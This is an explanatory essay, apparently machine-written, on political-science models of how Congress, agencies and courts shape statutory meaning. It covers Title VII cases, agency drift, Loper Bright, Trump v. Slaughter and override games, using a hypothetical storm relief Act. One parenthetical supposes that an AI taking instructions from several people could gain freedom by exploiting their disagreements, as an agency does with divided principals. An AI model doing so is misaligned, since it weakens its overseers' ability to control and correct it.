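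In *Title VII's Classification Bar*, Morenoff (2026) complains that the Court took this rule from the EEOC and cited only one provision of the statute, in a footnote. The pivot reading adds the objection that the Senate substitute refers to an employer's intention in two places, both of them changes that helped end the filibuster. One of them, section 706(g), allows a remedy only against an employer that has "intentionally" broken the law. Rodriguez and Weingast call this the "missing piece of the puzzle" in the debate over Griggs.

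Opponents of that view answer that the word appears only where Congress dealt with exemptions and remedies. *The Unfinished Mission of Title VII* (2022) argues that section 703(a) has no intent requirement, and that "intentional" meant only "not accidental". Each side can quote Humphrey, who said that the word would protect employers from liability for "inadvertent or accidental" discrimination, but also that an employer must have intended to discriminate.

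Nourse thinks a judge can decide the case from about three pages of debate. The company relied on a clause from John Tower of Texas that protects professionally developed ability tests if an employer does not design, intend or use them to discriminate. Tower proposed it after the Senate had voted to end debate, when opponents often try to win back what they have lost. The Senate rejected his first draft, which would have protected a test designed to show whether someone was "suitable or trainable" for work in the business. It then accepted the clause, a shorter version of that draft, by voice vote.

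Tower was targeting a ruling in Illinois, Dirksen's home state, where a hearing officer had decided that Motorola's test was unfair to disadvantaged groups. Jack Miller of Iowa, a conservative Republican who had decided late to support ending the filibuster, asked Humphrey whether the merit system clause already dealt with that problem. Humphrey said that it did, and that the negotiators had reviewed the whole Motorola case before adding the clause. Nourse trusts Miller because he had held out until the sponsors moderated the bill. McNollgast rely on pivotal members for the same reason, although Nourse criticises them for doing so.

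She concludes that the Senate rejected both a law that allowed every test and one that allowed none. The EEOC could reasonably choose the middle position, that a test must relate to the job. She does not claim that this justifies the whole idea of disparate impact.

Her middle position does not follow as easily as she suggests. Tower's rejected draft referred to work in "the particular business or enterprise", which is broader than a particular job. The Motorola ruling rested on much the same concern about unequal results as Griggs did, and Clifford Case said that no senator disagreed with Tower about that ruling. The exchange is good evidence that the pivotal Republicans wanted employers to remain free to test, but poor evidence that they wanted to protect a test that Duke Power introduced the day its segregation became illegal.

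### Did rulings like these end the bargaining?

In 2007 Rodriguez and Weingast made a larger claim in the Northwestern University Law Review about why Congress had passed so little progressive social legislation since the early 1970s. According to an early abstract, reproduced in the blog post *Treaty-Making and Adjudication* (2006), much of the reason is that interest groups persuaded courts to stretch existing laws beyond what pivotal legislators had accepted. Moderates learned that compromises might not hold and stopped making them.

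*Congressional Polarization Due to Maximizing Political Satisfaction* (Droske 2008) summarises their model, which has seven legislators arranged from left to right. The four on the left form the majority party. Suppose the seven have ideal points at 10, 20, 30, up to 70, and the status quo is 65. A bill at 40 wins five votes, because the fifth legislator, at 50, is 10 points from the bill and 15 from the status quo. Five votes out of seven are enough to end a filibuster.

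If everyone expects the courts to move the law to 30, the fifth legislator votes no, because the result would be 20 points from her position. The remaining four votes are still a majority, but they cannot end a filibuster. Her no vote also puts her back with her own party, so Congress looks more polarised although nobody's opinions have changed. If she is unsure what the courts will do, and each extra point of distance matters equally to her, she votes no when she thinks the chance of expansion is more than one-half.

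The model depends on how courts expand a law. If courts move every law 10 points to the left, the sponsors can write a bill at 50, expect a result of 40, and keep the pivotal senator's vote. Bargaining breaks down only if moderates cannot write language that courts will follow, or cannot predict how judges will interpret it. The clearest support for the argument would be a record of moderates who refused to vote for a bill and cited earlier rulings as their reason.

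The dispute over the Civil Rights Act of 1990 comes close. President George H. W. Bush vetoed the bill, which would have made disparate-impact suits easier to win, saying it would lead employers to adopt quotas. The Senate fell one vote short of overriding him. Congress and the president agreed on a revised bill the next year, so mistrust delayed a bargain but did not prevent it.

Other laws fit the theory badly. In 1972, a year after Griggs, Congress strengthened Title VII by letting the EEOC sue. In 1990 large majorities from both parties passed the Americans with Disabilities Act, whose ban on job discrimination borrowed much from Title VII. *Title VII as Precedent* (2018) describes a "remarkable record" of amendments in which Congress rejected narrow readings of the job discrimination laws. Weber came in 1979, too late to explain a decline that began in the early 1970s. Conservatives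 were also leaving the Democrats and liberals were leaving the Republicans, which could have produced the same gridlock even if no judge had stretched a statute.

Nourse doubts that legislators follow the courts closely enough for the mechanism to work, because they want to be re-elected and voters rarely punish them for how a court later read a clause. She accepts that a widely known trend in judges' rulings might affect votes, especially if it became an election issue. Quotas did become an election issue, so her objection is weaker against the theory's best example than against the theory in general.

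Slocum (2008), in *The Problematic Nature of Contractionist Statutory Interpretations*, accepts the theory but considers it out of date, because courts now more often err by reading statutes too narrowly. He thinks narrow readings may not deter moderates, which fits the model. If courts moved the law from 40 to 50, all five supporters would still prefer it to the status quo of 65. But the legislator at 10 would gain 15 points instead of 25, and might decide the bill was no longer worth the effort.

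### Where Weber stands in 2026

Weber was still binding after the Supreme Court's latest major ruling on who can sue under Title VII, in 2025. Brennan had limited it to temporary plans that correct an obvious imbalance in jobs with a history of segregation. These plans may not make white workers lose their jobs or bar them from advancing. In 1987 the Court applied the same approach to a California county agency that had promoted a woman over a man with a slightly better interview score.

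The Civil Rights Act of 1991 strengthened the legal basis for Griggs by writing disparate impact into Title VII and setting out what each side has to prove. According to an article for the Federalist Society, this did not ratify Griggs, but a provision on how to establish a disparate impact claim seems to do just that. However, in April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give enforcement in such cases as low a priority as the law allows.

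On Weber, the 1991 Act is much less clear. Congress provided that its amendments do not affect affirmative action that is "in accordance with the law", without saying whether Kaiser's plan would qualify. Supporters of affirmative action could take this as approval of Weber, and opponents could hope a later Court would change the law. Another amendment makes it illegal for race to be even one "motivating factor" in an employment decision, which would help a plaintiff like Weber today.

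In 2023 the Court ruled against race-conscious admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina. The case concerned the Constitution and Title VI, which covers institutions that receive federal money, so it did not decide what private employers may do. But Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote separately that the wording of Title VI closely matches that of Title VII, and critics of Weber have since used the comparison.

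In *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025), a heterosexual woman said she had lost a promotion, and then her job, to gay colleagues. Some lower courts had required members of majority groups to produce extra evidence before their cases could go ahead. The justices unanimously rejected that requirement because Title VII protects "any individual" and does not distinguish between majority and minority plaintiffs. They did not overrule *Weber*, and Ames had not challenged an affirmative action plan.

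An employer that copied Kaiser's plan in 2026 would therefore have a Supreme Court precedent on its side, but good reason to worry about relying on it. The EEOC declared in 2025 that Title VII forbids employers to balance their workforces by race. Judges who read statutes as the Court did in Ames could rule for a plaintiff like Weber based on the words "any individual" alone, without asking what Dirksen's colleagues had agreed to.

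## Who controls the agency that applies the law?

Agencies usually interpret a statute before judges do. In *Griggs*, the justices took their rule about job tests from the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission. In the storm relief case, the Department of Agriculture will decide what "small" means long before the farmer with 300 acres gets to court. Whether its decision fits the bargain made in Congress depends partly on whom its officials have reason to please.

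### Control without hearings

Congress rarely holds searching hearings on agencies, and some scholars took this as evidence that agencies do what they like. The "congressional dominance" hypothesis offers another explanation. Oversight committees influence an agency's budget, powers and senior appointments, so officials may avoid trouble by doing what a committee wants, which leaves the committee with no reason to hold a hearing.

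Suppose the Department's officials would like to pay farms of up to 800 acres, while the agriculture committee wants a limit of 250. Paying the larger farms is worth 10 to the officials, but if the committee found out, it would cut the Department's budget, a loss they value at 30. With an even chance of discovery, their expected loss is 15, which is more than the gain of 10, so they keep to 250. An observer would see the same limit and no budget cut if the committee had no interest in storm relief and the officials happened to prefer 250.

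Weingast and Mark Moran made this point in a 1982 magazine article, now online at the Cato Institute. They compared the threat to a "club behind the door", which a committee seldom has to use if the threat works. Rare hearings are therefore consistent with both theories, so we need other evidence to choose between them.

Weingast and Moran (1983), in *Bureaucratic Discretion or Congressional Control?*, looked for that evidence at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer protection law. In the late 1970s the FTC proposed restricting television advertising aimed at children and acted against several industries at once. In 1979 and 1980 Congress held hostile hearings, briefly let the agency's funding lapse, and passed a law curbing its powers. Many observers concluded that Congress had finally regained control of an agency that had been acting on its own.

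Weingast and Moran thought the overseers had changed, not the FTC. The agency had begun its ambitious projects when the Senate subcommittee overseeing it wanted more consumer protection. By 1979 nearly all of that subcommittee's members had left, including its chairman, Frank Moss of Utah, who lost his seat in 1976.

They also ran a statistical test on the FTC's cases from the mid-1960s to the mid-1970s. They measured the subcommittee's preferences by its members' ratings from Americans for Democratic Action, a liberal pressure group. If Congress controlled the agency, the mix of cases should have changed with those ratings. A more liberal subcommittee, for example, should have led to more consumer credit cases. They found that the mix did change with the ratings, and concluded that the FTC was sensitive even to small changes in the subcommittee's membership.

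The political scientist Terry Moe attacked both the theory and the FTC studies in 1987. According to the summary in adambrown.info's *Moe*, he objected that the theory's supporters assume that control exists and then illustrate how it might work, which shows only that control is possible. He also thought they focused too much on Congress and too little on the other institutions that influence agencies.

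The FTC's history gives some support to the second complaint. In 1969 a group led by the consumer campaigner Ralph Nader and a commission of the American Bar Association both published damaging reports on the agency. President Nixon then appointed a reforming chairman, and after him the man who had led the Bar Association's commission. These new leaders would probably have changed the agency's caseload whatever the subcommittee wanted. The study covers few years, and in some of them the president and the subcommittee were pushing the agency in much the same direction, so their effects are hard to separate.

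### Patrols and alarms

The threat of a budget cut works only if the committee is likely to find out what officials are doing. McCubbins and the political scientist Thomas Schwartz explained in 1984 how busy legislators manage this. They distinguished two kinds of oversight:

- **Police patrols.** A committee examines a sample of an agency's decisions on its own initiative, through hearings, reports and field studies.
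- **Fire alarms.** Congress sets up rules that let citizens and interest groups examine an agency's decisions, complain about them, and take the agency to court.

They argued that legislators prefer fire alarms. With patrols, legislators spend time on decisions that nobody minds and may miss the one that infuriates their supporters. With alarms, the people who are hurt do most of the monitoring, and legislators get the credit for helping them.

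The difference can change what officials do. If the agriculture committee has time to review only one in five of the Department's decisions, the officials' expected loss from paying large farms falls to 6, less than the 10 they gain, so they make the payments. If disappointed applicants and their associations can see the files and complain, the chance of discovery may return to one-half, and the officials go back to 250.

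However, only people who know and care about a decision will sound the alarm. A farmer whom the Department wrongly refuses to pay has good reason to write to his senator, but a large grower whom it wrongly pays will keep quiet, and the taxpayers who lose a few cents each are unlikely to hear about it. An agency overseen this way is therefore more likely to get into trouble for wrongly refusing a payment than for wrongly making one. Groups may also exaggerate, so a committee has to work out which complaints are worth its time.

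### How an agency can rewrite the bargain

A complaint also does no good if the people who hear it cannot agree on a remedy. McCubbins, Noll and Weingast's 1987 and 1989 work on agencies focused on this problem, which political scientists call bureaucratic drift. Officials move a policy away from what the enacting coalition agreed to, and Congress cannot move it back.

In this simplified example, everyone involved in the storm relief Act understood "small" to mean up to 250 acres, but the Act left the definition to the Department. The president preferred 200 acres, the decisive senator 250, and the decisive member of the House 400. The Department's officials want 500. Congress cannot override a veto.

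If the Department sets the limit at 400, the president and the Senate will be angry, but the House now has what it wants and will reject any bill to lower the figure. The Department has moved the policy by 150 acres, and the farmer with 300 gets a grant the coalition never meant to give him.

The officials will not set the limit at 500, because all three would then prefer a lower one and a bill could pass. If the Senate wrote the bill and the House could only accept or reject it, the Senate could lower the limit to about 300, which is as far from the House's preferred 400 as 500 is. The Department would then end up with a lower limit than the 400 it could have kept.

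The range from 200 to 400 is a gridlock interval, so an official free to choose any point in it can in effect make law.

### Writing the controls in advance

Once the Department has acted, at least one veto player may like the result and block any attempt to reverse it. McNollgast therefore expect the coalition to protect itself by writing procedures into the Act while it is still bargaining. *The Political Economy of Law*, a later survey by McNollgast, describes such procedures as rational attempts to shape the decisions of agencies, courts and even future politicians.

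Several of these devices could protect the 250-acre bargain:

- **A deadline.** The Department must publish its definition within 90 days, while most of the people who made the deal are still in office.
- **A burden of proof.** Anyone with more than 250 acres must show that one family works the land.
- **Advance notice.** The Department must publish a draft and answer comments before it pays anyone.
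- **A right of appeal.** An association of small farmers can sue if the Department pays large growers.

The burden of proof can matter a great deal. A company must show that a new drug is safe and effective before selling it in the United States. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, the Environmental Protection Agency had to show that a chemical already on the market posed an unreasonable risk. The agency spent ten years preparing a ban on most uses of asbestos, but in 1991 an appeals court threw out most of the ban, partly because the agency had not shown that milder measures would fail. Congress did not change the test until 2016.

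Advance notice is weaker on its own. If the Department publishes a draft with a limit of 400 acres, the president and the Senate learn about it in time, but the House can refuse to pass anything and wait for the draft to take effect. The Senate needs a threat that works without the House's help, such as refusing to approve the Department's next budget. A right of appeal is stronger because the small farmers can go to a judge, who does not need a majority in either chamber to enforce the Act. (Judges may have aims of their own, and may think about how the present Congress will react.)

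McNollgast also argue that procedures can "stack the deck" in favour of the groups the coalition wanted to help. For example, the "detailed statement" that the National Environmental Policy Act requires gives environmental groups the information they need to challenge a project, as the opponents of the Chesapeake Bay plant did, so Congress does not have to follow each licence. If those groups' concerns change, their objections change too, and the agency has to respond even without a new law.

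The evidence that this works is mixed. In 1998 the political scientist Steven Balla studied a reform of Medicare's payments to doctors, which Congress had designed to help general practitioners at the expense of specialists. The agency had to take comments on its draft rules, including from specialists, but Balla found no sign that this requirement made it especially responsive to the doctors Congress had favoured.

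### Which Congress does the agency obey?

If Weingast and Moran are right, the FTC answered to the senators who sat on its oversight subcommittee at the time, and they had not necessarily supported the laws it was enforcing. An agency can therefore obey the current Congress and still abandon the bargain behind a statute.

Murray Horn and Shepsle called this "coalitional drift" in 1989 and saw a trade-off between the two kinds of drift. Suppose the storm relief Act lets the agriculture committee veto any change to the definition of "small", which stops the Department from raising the limit to 400 acres today. If members from districts with large farms take over the committee in five years, they could use the same power to encourage the Department to raise it. A commission whose members serve long terms and are hard to dismiss would resist the new committee, but it could also resist today's.

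Jonathan Macey replied in 1992 that careful agency design can limit both kinds of drift. If the Department's only job is to help small farmers, its staff and the groups it works with will probably defend the 250-acre limit against any later committee. Macey also doubted the value of procedures that slow an agency down, because delay gives the next Congress and new interest groups time to change the policy.

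For a judge looking for the original bargain, an agency's reading of a statute is useful evidence if the enacting coalition was still monitoring the agency when officials adopted that reading. Later readings may reflect only the wishes of those who have monitored the agency since.

### More than one master

Rodriguez describes regulation as a continuing competition among institutions for control. An agency has several principals: the president appoints its leaders, the Senate confirms them, both chambers vote on its budget, and courts can overturn its decisions. In 1996 Thomas Hammond and Jack Knott modelled these relationships together and argued that neither Congress nor the president always controls the bureaucracy, and that who has more control depends on what each of them wants.

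The table returns to the Department that would like a limit of 500 acres, and varies only what its principals want.

| President, Senate and House want | Limits that no bill could change | What the Department does |
|---|---|---|
| 240, 250 and 270 acres | 240 to 270 | Sets 270 |
| 200, 250 and 400 acres | 200 to 400 | Sets 400 |
| 550, 250 and 400 acres | 250 to 550 | Sets 500, its own preference |

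The further apart the principals are, the more freedom the Department has. In the first row it looks like the faithful servant of Congress, and in the third like a runaway bureaucracy, although its officials want the same thing in both. Adding another principal makes no difference if what it wants lies between the others, and gives the Department more room if it does not. (An AI that takes instructions from several people could gain freedom in the same way.)

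The model also suggests caution about the FTC studies. When the president and the subcommittee want similar things, an agency that obeys one will appear to obey both, and an agency that shares its overseers' aims will appear to obey them even when it is only pursuing its own. Researchers therefore learn most from periods when the president and the subcommittee disagree.

In 1991, Dan Wood and Richard Waterman tested several ways politicians can control agencies. They tracked the activities of seven federal agencies over time, such as the number of inspections, and looked for changes after political events in the late Carter and early Reagan years. All seven agencies responded. New appointments had a larger effect than budget changes, legislation, signals from Congress or reorganisations.

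That finding fits poorly with the simplest version of congressional dominance, which relies heavily on budgets and committee pressure. But it doesn't show that the president is in charge, because he shares the appointment power with the Senate. Wood's earlier work on clean air enforcement also found limits to what elected officials could do when an agency had the resources and the will to resist them.

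Principals can also weaken each other's oversight, a problem that Sean Gailmard modelled in 2009. Imagine that two committees would each gain 5 from exposing waste in the storm relief programme, but that a committee must give up 6 to investigate. A single committee that gained the whole 10 would investigate. With two, each hopes the other will investigate, and neither does. If the committees disagree about the grants, the result may be even worse for whichever wants to investigate, because the other can use its own hearings to defend the Department.

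### Judges after Loper Bright

Until 2024, agencies had extra room to drift because the Supreme Court's 1984 decision in *Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council* required judges to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute that it administered. If 200 and 400 acres were both reasonable readings of "small", the Department could pick either and later switch to the other.

In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court overruled *Chevron*. Judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means, and they need not follow an agency's view merely because the words are unclear. They may still find that view persuasive, especially if the agency adopted it around the time the law passed and has kept it since.

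For the storm relief Act, a judge will therefore choose one meaning of "small", and a new administration cannot change it by writing a new rule. If the Act had covered "small farms, as the Secretary of Agriculture may define them", the Department would keep its discretion, and a court would mainly check that it had stayed within the limits of that power. Sponsors now have to include such a phrase if they want to leave a hard choice to officials, and they have a stronger reason to omit it if they want to prevent drift.

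Even with this change, the bargain may not survive. A judge who knows nothing about the holdout may decide that "small" means 400 acres, and the House would then protect that ruling as it would have protected the Department's rule.

### The president and the commissioners

Congress has often tried to protect an agency's decisions by giving them to a commission whose members the president cannot dismiss at will. The 1914 law that created the FTC provided for five commissioners with seven-year terms, whom the president could remove only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". The Supreme Court upheld that restriction in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), after President Franklin Roosevelt dismissed a commissioner who opposed his policies.

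In March 2025 President Trump dismissed the FTC's two remaining Democratic commissioners, saying their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. One of them, Rebecca Slaughter, sued. The D.C. Circuit refused to pause an order reinstating her because it considered itself bound by *Humphrey's*, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections*.

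In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), six Supreme Court justices ruled against Slaughter and overruled whatever remained of the 1935 decision. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the FTC exercises executive power, which the Constitution gives to the president alone. He left open whether Congress can restrict removals at the Federal Reserve and at specialised courts such as the Tax Court. According to the dissent, dozens of agencies had leaders whom the president could remove only for cause.

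Roberts also drew on an argument much like Weingast and Moran's about the FTC, the agency they had studied. He denied that commissions are independent of politics, and quoted an earlier opinion that protecting an agency from the president often leads only to "increased subservience to congressional direction". He supported this with a 2001 article by Elena Kagan, one of the three dissenters in *Slaughter*. But the evidence that Congress controls the FTC is open to the objections Moe raised, and Wood and Waterman found that appointments mattered more than anything a committee did alone.

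Justice Sonia Sotomayor's dissent is closer to McNollgast's account of procedure. She argued that Congress had created these agencies on the understanding that their members would have some protection from removal, and that the majority had kept the agencies' powers while dropping that condition. Her best evidence is that within weeks of *Humphrey's*, the House amended the bill creating the National Labor Relations Board to add the protection, and the committee wrote in its report that the purpose was to embody the decision in the statute. McNollgast give heavy weight to both amendments and committee reports of this kind.

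The evidence for other agencies is less direct. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who agreed with the majority, asked whether Congress would have given commissions so much power had it known that presidents would control them. He thought "very possibly not", though he allowed that it might have, since it had also given wide powers to agencies whose heads the president could always dismiss. He cited a 1941 history of the commissions, which found that nobody had proposed setting up the FTC unless it was independent. The Securities and Exchange Commission's statute, by contrast, does not formally protect its commissioners from dismissal, though the agency had generally been independent in practice.

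McNollgast would ask whether the enacting coalition would have passed the law without the protection. Roberts left that question for a later case about severability, the doctrine on how much of a statute survives when part of it is invalid. He pointed out that the justices had usually removed only the invalid clause. If a coalition gave the FTC its powers on condition that no president could direct them, removing only that clause again changes the terms of the deal after the law has passed.

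Gorsuch worried mainly about a "ratchet", in which Congress can give away power by a simple majority but needs two-thirds of both chambers to take it back, because a president who likes having the power will veto the bill. He thought any remedy might therefore have to come from the courts.

The effect could be large in the one-line example. Suppose the storm relief Act had let an independent commission define "small", and its members favoured 250 acres. After *Slaughter*, a president who prefers 200 could replace the commissioners and get 200, although he had to accept 250 to get the bill. Congress could not restore 250 over his veto. If his successor preferred 600, the commission could triple the limit to 600 without a new Act, and the successor would veto any bill to lower it.

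Procedures other than removal protection still constrain the president. The commission must follow the Act's rules on evidence and notice, the Senate must confirm new members, and small farmers can sue. Under *Loper Bright*, a judge would decide the meaning of "small" unless the Act had left the definition to the commission. The president's new power therefore matters most where Congress delegated broadly, as it did when it let the FTC define "unfair or deceptive" business practices.

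It is unclear how far down the federal workforce the ruling reaches. The ABA Journal reports that the administrative law scholar Gillian Metzger found some of its language "exceptionally broad" and thought it could give Trump direct control over virtually all federal employees. Sotomayor raised the same concern about civil servants, who do most of the work of applying statutes. If presidents could also dismiss civil servants at will, agencies would have less freedom to exploit disagreements between the president and Congress, and the president would have more.

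## Which Congress do judges follow, the past one or the present one?

Justices who have to decide what "small" means can look for the bargain behind the storm relief Act, as McNollgast advise. But if the current Congress dislikes their answer, it can change the Act. A second family of models predicts that judges pay attention to the current Congress instead of the one that passed the Act. These models assume that judges have policy preferences of their own and do not want Congress to undo their decisions.

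### Rulings that Congress cannot undo

Eskridge (1994), in *Post-Enactment Legislative Signals*, traces this approach to Brian Marks's 1989 doctoral thesis on *Grove City College v. Bell* (1984). In that case, the Supreme Court held that a ban on sex discrimination covered only the college programme that received federal money. Congress reversed the ruling in 1988, over President Reagan's veto.

In the override game, justices interpret a statute while anticipating whether Congress and the president will respond by passing a new one. Suppose the coalition behind the storm relief Act agreed on a limit of 250 acres, and the case reaches the Supreme Court 12 years later. The president now wants 300 acres, the decisive senator 350 and the decisive member of the House 500, and Congress cannot override a veto. Congress and the president would therefore leave in place any limit from 300 to 500, the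 gridlock interval.

| Limit the justices would like | Their ruling if they think ahead | What happens if they rule as they like |
|---|---|---|
| 100 acres | 300 | Congress raises the limit to between 300 and 500 |
| 250 acres | 300 | Congress raises the limit to between 300 and 350 |
| 400 acres | 400 | Nothing |
| 800 acres | 500 | Congress lowers the limit to between 300 and 500 |

The original bargain is no longer safe. The enacting coalition would have given the farmer with 300 acres nothing, but any justices who anticipate the present Congress's response will give him a grant, whatever their own preferences.

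Other scholars added players to the game. John Ferejohn and Charles Shipan (1990) put an agency at the start of the sequence. Rafael Gely and Pablo Spiller (1990) applied the game to *Grove City* and to a dispute over car safety rules. If a committee chair who wants 600 acres can also refuse to let a bill out of committee, the safe range extends to 600. The Sierra Club's clean air rule survived attempts at repeal for a similar reason.

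Eskridge and Ferejohn named their 1992 version "The Article I, Section 7 Game", after the clause of the Constitution that requires a bill to pass both chambers and go to the president. Bershteyn (2004) writes in *An Article I, Section 7 Perspective on Administrative Law Remedies* that scholars have used this kind of analysis to recommend changes to constitutional law, statutory interpretation and the *Chevron* doctrine.

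In *Law as Equilibrium*, Eskridge and Frickey (1994) expect the Court to enforce legislative deals in the short run and follow new political balances over time. The override game alone does not predict that the Court will enforce deals in the short run. Even on the day the Act passed, justices who wanted 800 acres could have set the limit at 400, as the Department of Agriculture could, because the House would have blocked an override. They would enforce the 250-acre deal only if they felt some loyalty to it.

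### The price of loyalty

Weingast also worked on the override game. In 1992 he and Ferejohn contrasted judges who think ahead with a "naive textualist", who stays as close as possible to what the enacting legislature wanted and ignores whether the ruling will last. The label is confusing, because a judge who looks for what legislators wanted is closer to an intentionalist. Schwartz, Spiller and Urbiztondo (1994), in *A Positive Theory of Legislative Intent*, call this behavior foolhardy for the Court, because Congress would then overturn the original statute more often.

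Whether judges follow the past Congress or the present one depends on how likely the present one is to override them. Suppose the justices care only about the original bargain, which set the limit at 250 acres, and an override would set it at 325. If they rule 250, they end up 75 acres from the bargain if Congress overrides them and exactly on it if Congress does not. If they concede 300 at the start, they are certain to end up 50 acres away. Conceding is the better choice only if the chance of an override is more than two in three.

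An override may also come too late for the people in the original case. In 1991 Congress overrode a ruling that had limited lawsuits over racial discrimination at work, but in *Rivers v. Roadway Express* (1994) the Court held that the new law did not apply retroactively. Eskridge and Frickey observe that neither Congress nor the president wanted to reopen the subject after the exhausting effort of passing the law.

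### How much do the members care?

Schwartz and colleagues include the effort of overriding a ruling in their model. Their Congress has one chamber and one pivotal member, whose ideal policy is P. She loses α in utility for each unit of distance between the policy and P, and T if she overrides a ruling. She accepts a ruling unless its distance from P times α is more than T, so the justices can move the policy as far as P + T/α without being overridden.

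Suppose a legislator who can get an override passed wants a limit of 350 acres. She loses 1 unit of value for each acre the limit is from 350, and she would have to give up 100 units to pass an override. The justices can then set the limit as high as 450 acres. If she loses 2 units per acre, they can go only to 400. If they go higher in either case, she passes a new law that sets the limit back to 350.

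If the justices knew all three numbers, Congress would never need to override them. In the model, they know P but not how much she cares or how hard she would find an override, and even she does not learn exactly how hard until the time comes. So they must weigh the appeal of a bolder ruling against the higher risk that Congress will override it.

A member who cares a lot and could easily pass an override wants the justices to know this. She can show it through something that takes time and effort, such as a detailed statute, a long committee report or an extensive floor debate. But a member who could not pass an override would like the justices to believe the same of her.

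The article gives a numerical example with four equally likely kinds of member. The table shows what each would gain by convincing the justices that she cares a lot and can easily pass an override.

| Pivotal member | Gain from the signal | Cost of the signal | Does she send it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cares a lot, override easy | 0.0935 | 0.090 | Yes |
| Cares less, override easy | 0.0943 | 0.106 | No |
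| Cares a lot, override hard | 0.1243 | 0.130 | No |
| Cares less, override hard | 0.1189 | 0.150 | No |

The other three would each gain more from the signal than the member who sends it, so it works only because sending it would also be a greater burden for them. If one unit in the model stands for 100 acres, the justices set the limit 70 acres above her ideal when she signals and 88 acres above it when she does not. Her signal lowers the chance that she will override them from 57% to 42%.

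The result is fragile, since she would stop signalling if it cost her about 4% more. The model also assumes that the court knows what the pivotal member wanted, which is what McNollgast most want to learn. Schwartz and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that recorded votes might help a court that was unsure what that member wanted, though members could then vote strategically to mislead it.

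McNollgast also look for actions that take effort, but they treat them as evidence of what members agreed to. In Schwartz and colleagues' model, the effort of making a record matters more than its contents, because it shows the justices that someone may fight back. The two approaches therefore weigh old and new evidence differently. Suppose ten years after the storm relief Act passed, the agriculture committee wrote a long report insisting that "small" includes 500 acres. McNollgast would ignore the report because it could not have influenced anyone's vote on the Act. Schwartz and colleagues would give it more weight than the original record if the members had changed since then.

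### Two Courts, two attitudes

Eskridge thinks this model fits the Supreme Court under Chief Justice Warren Burger, from 1969 to 1986, much better than the Court under his successor, William Rehnquist.

One of his examples is a 1978 case about whether part of the Voting Rights Act of 1965 applied to the city of Sheffield, Alabama. The dissent had strong arguments from the text and from what legislators expected in 1965. The majority relied on evidence from the 1970s, when even the Act's critics in Congress had assumed that it covered cities. In *Bob Jones University v. United States* (1983), the Court let the tax authorities deny an exemption to a university that discriminated by race. Members of Congress had rejected amendments to stop such denials, and had extended the policy to social clubs.

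Even then, the Court did not always follow signals from Congress. In *TVA v. Hill* (1978), it stopped work on a nearly finished dam to protect a small fish, the snail darter, although the appropriations committees had kept funding the dam and had written that it should go ahead. Eskridge attributes this to mixed signals, since the sponsors of the Endangered Species Act and the committees behind it had wanted strict protection. But Congress did what the later signals had suggested, passing a law in 1979 that allowed the dam.

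In 1989 the Rehnquist Court had to decide whether a ban on age discrimination applied to a public pension plan in Ohio. A conference committee had addressed the issue in its report on a 1978 amendment, but the Court said the report was of little help in understanding the original Act. Congress overrode the ruling the next year. In *Patterson v. McLean Credit Union*, also from 1989, 66 senators and 118 members of the House signed a brief supporting a black woman who had sued her employer for racial harassment. The justices kept the precedent that allowed such suits against private employers but read it so narrowly that she lost. Congress overrode that ruling in 1991.

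Eskridge suggests that the later justices had principled reasons for ignoring these signals. They may have wanted Congress to change the law only by passing new legislation, not by trying to influence judges informally. But he doubts they were neutral, because he thinks their civil rights rulings reflected ideology more than careful reading of the text. Selmi (2012) argues that the Court took a more strategic approach to job discrimination after the 1991 Act, so the justices may have learned from being too bold.

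Eskridge also objects that the model's judges care only about policy. In *Griffin v. Oceanic Contractors* (1982), an employer had withheld $412.50 from an injured welder. The statute set a penalty of two days' pay for every day of delay, and the trial court had limited this to $6,881.60. Rehnquist, writing for the majority, applied the words literally and arrived at $302,790.40. He probably did not want to give the welder such a windfall, and because Congress rarely overrides the Court on labour disputes, he could have chosen a smaller award with little risk. Eskridge concludes that many judges care about the law's coherence, often more than about the result.

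### Do the justices' votes show it?

In *Separation-of-Powers Games in the Positive Theory of Congress and Courts* (1997), Segal tested the override game on the justices' votes in statutory cases from 1947 to 1992. He compared a model in which they vote for the policy they prefer with one in which they adjust to what Congress would accept. He found some signs of adjustment, but most of his tests did not support it, and direct comparisons clearly favoured the first model. In 2003 Mario Bergara, Barak Richman and Spiller reanalysed Segal's data with different statistical methods and concluded that the justices did adjust to Congress.

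The two theories are hard to tell apart because they usually predict the same vote. Suppose the safe range is 300 to 500 acres and a justice would like 800. If she thinks ahead she will settle for 500, but either way she votes for a farmer with 400 acres. Her vote would differ only for a farmer with between 500 and 800 acres. If her ideal is 400, thinking ahead doesn't change her vote.

Averages can therefore hide a real effect. If Congress limited the justices' choices in one case out of five, and this changed their votes by 20 percentage points in those cases, the average change overall would be only 4 points. To work out which rulings are safe, a researcher also has to decide who is pivotal in Congress, and political scientists disagree about that.

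Another test is whether Congress carries out the threat. *The Influence of Congressional Preferences on Legislative Overrides of Supreme Court Decisions* finds that between 1946 and 1990, Congress was more likely to override rulings that were further from what pivotal legislators wanted. This supports the game's account of Congress, but it does not show that the justices consider the threat.

The same study found that Congress acts on its preferences whether a ruling rests on a statute or on the Constitution. This challenges scholars who think justices need to worry about Congress mainly in statutory cases. The political scientist Lee Epstein, writing in Jotwell, summarises their reasoning that Congress cannot reverse a constitutional ruling by a simple majority. Yet a study described in Law & Liberty's *Constitutional Overrides?* found that Congress overrode 12 of the 41 rulings in which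 the Rehnquist Court struck down federal laws, or 29%, compared with under 10% of statutory rulings. Those percentages do not prove that constitutional rulings are easier to override, because a ruling that strikes down an Act of Congress is almost bound to get members' attention, whereas many statutory cases settle minor points that few of them notice.

### Fewer overrides

Christiansen and Eskridge's *Congressional Overrides of Supreme Court Statutory Interpretation Decisions, 1967–2011* (2014) counts the statutory rulings that Congress overrode. Election Law Blog gives the total as 276, about six a year. Christiansen and Eskridge call the 1990s a "golden age" of overrides and date the decline from 1999.

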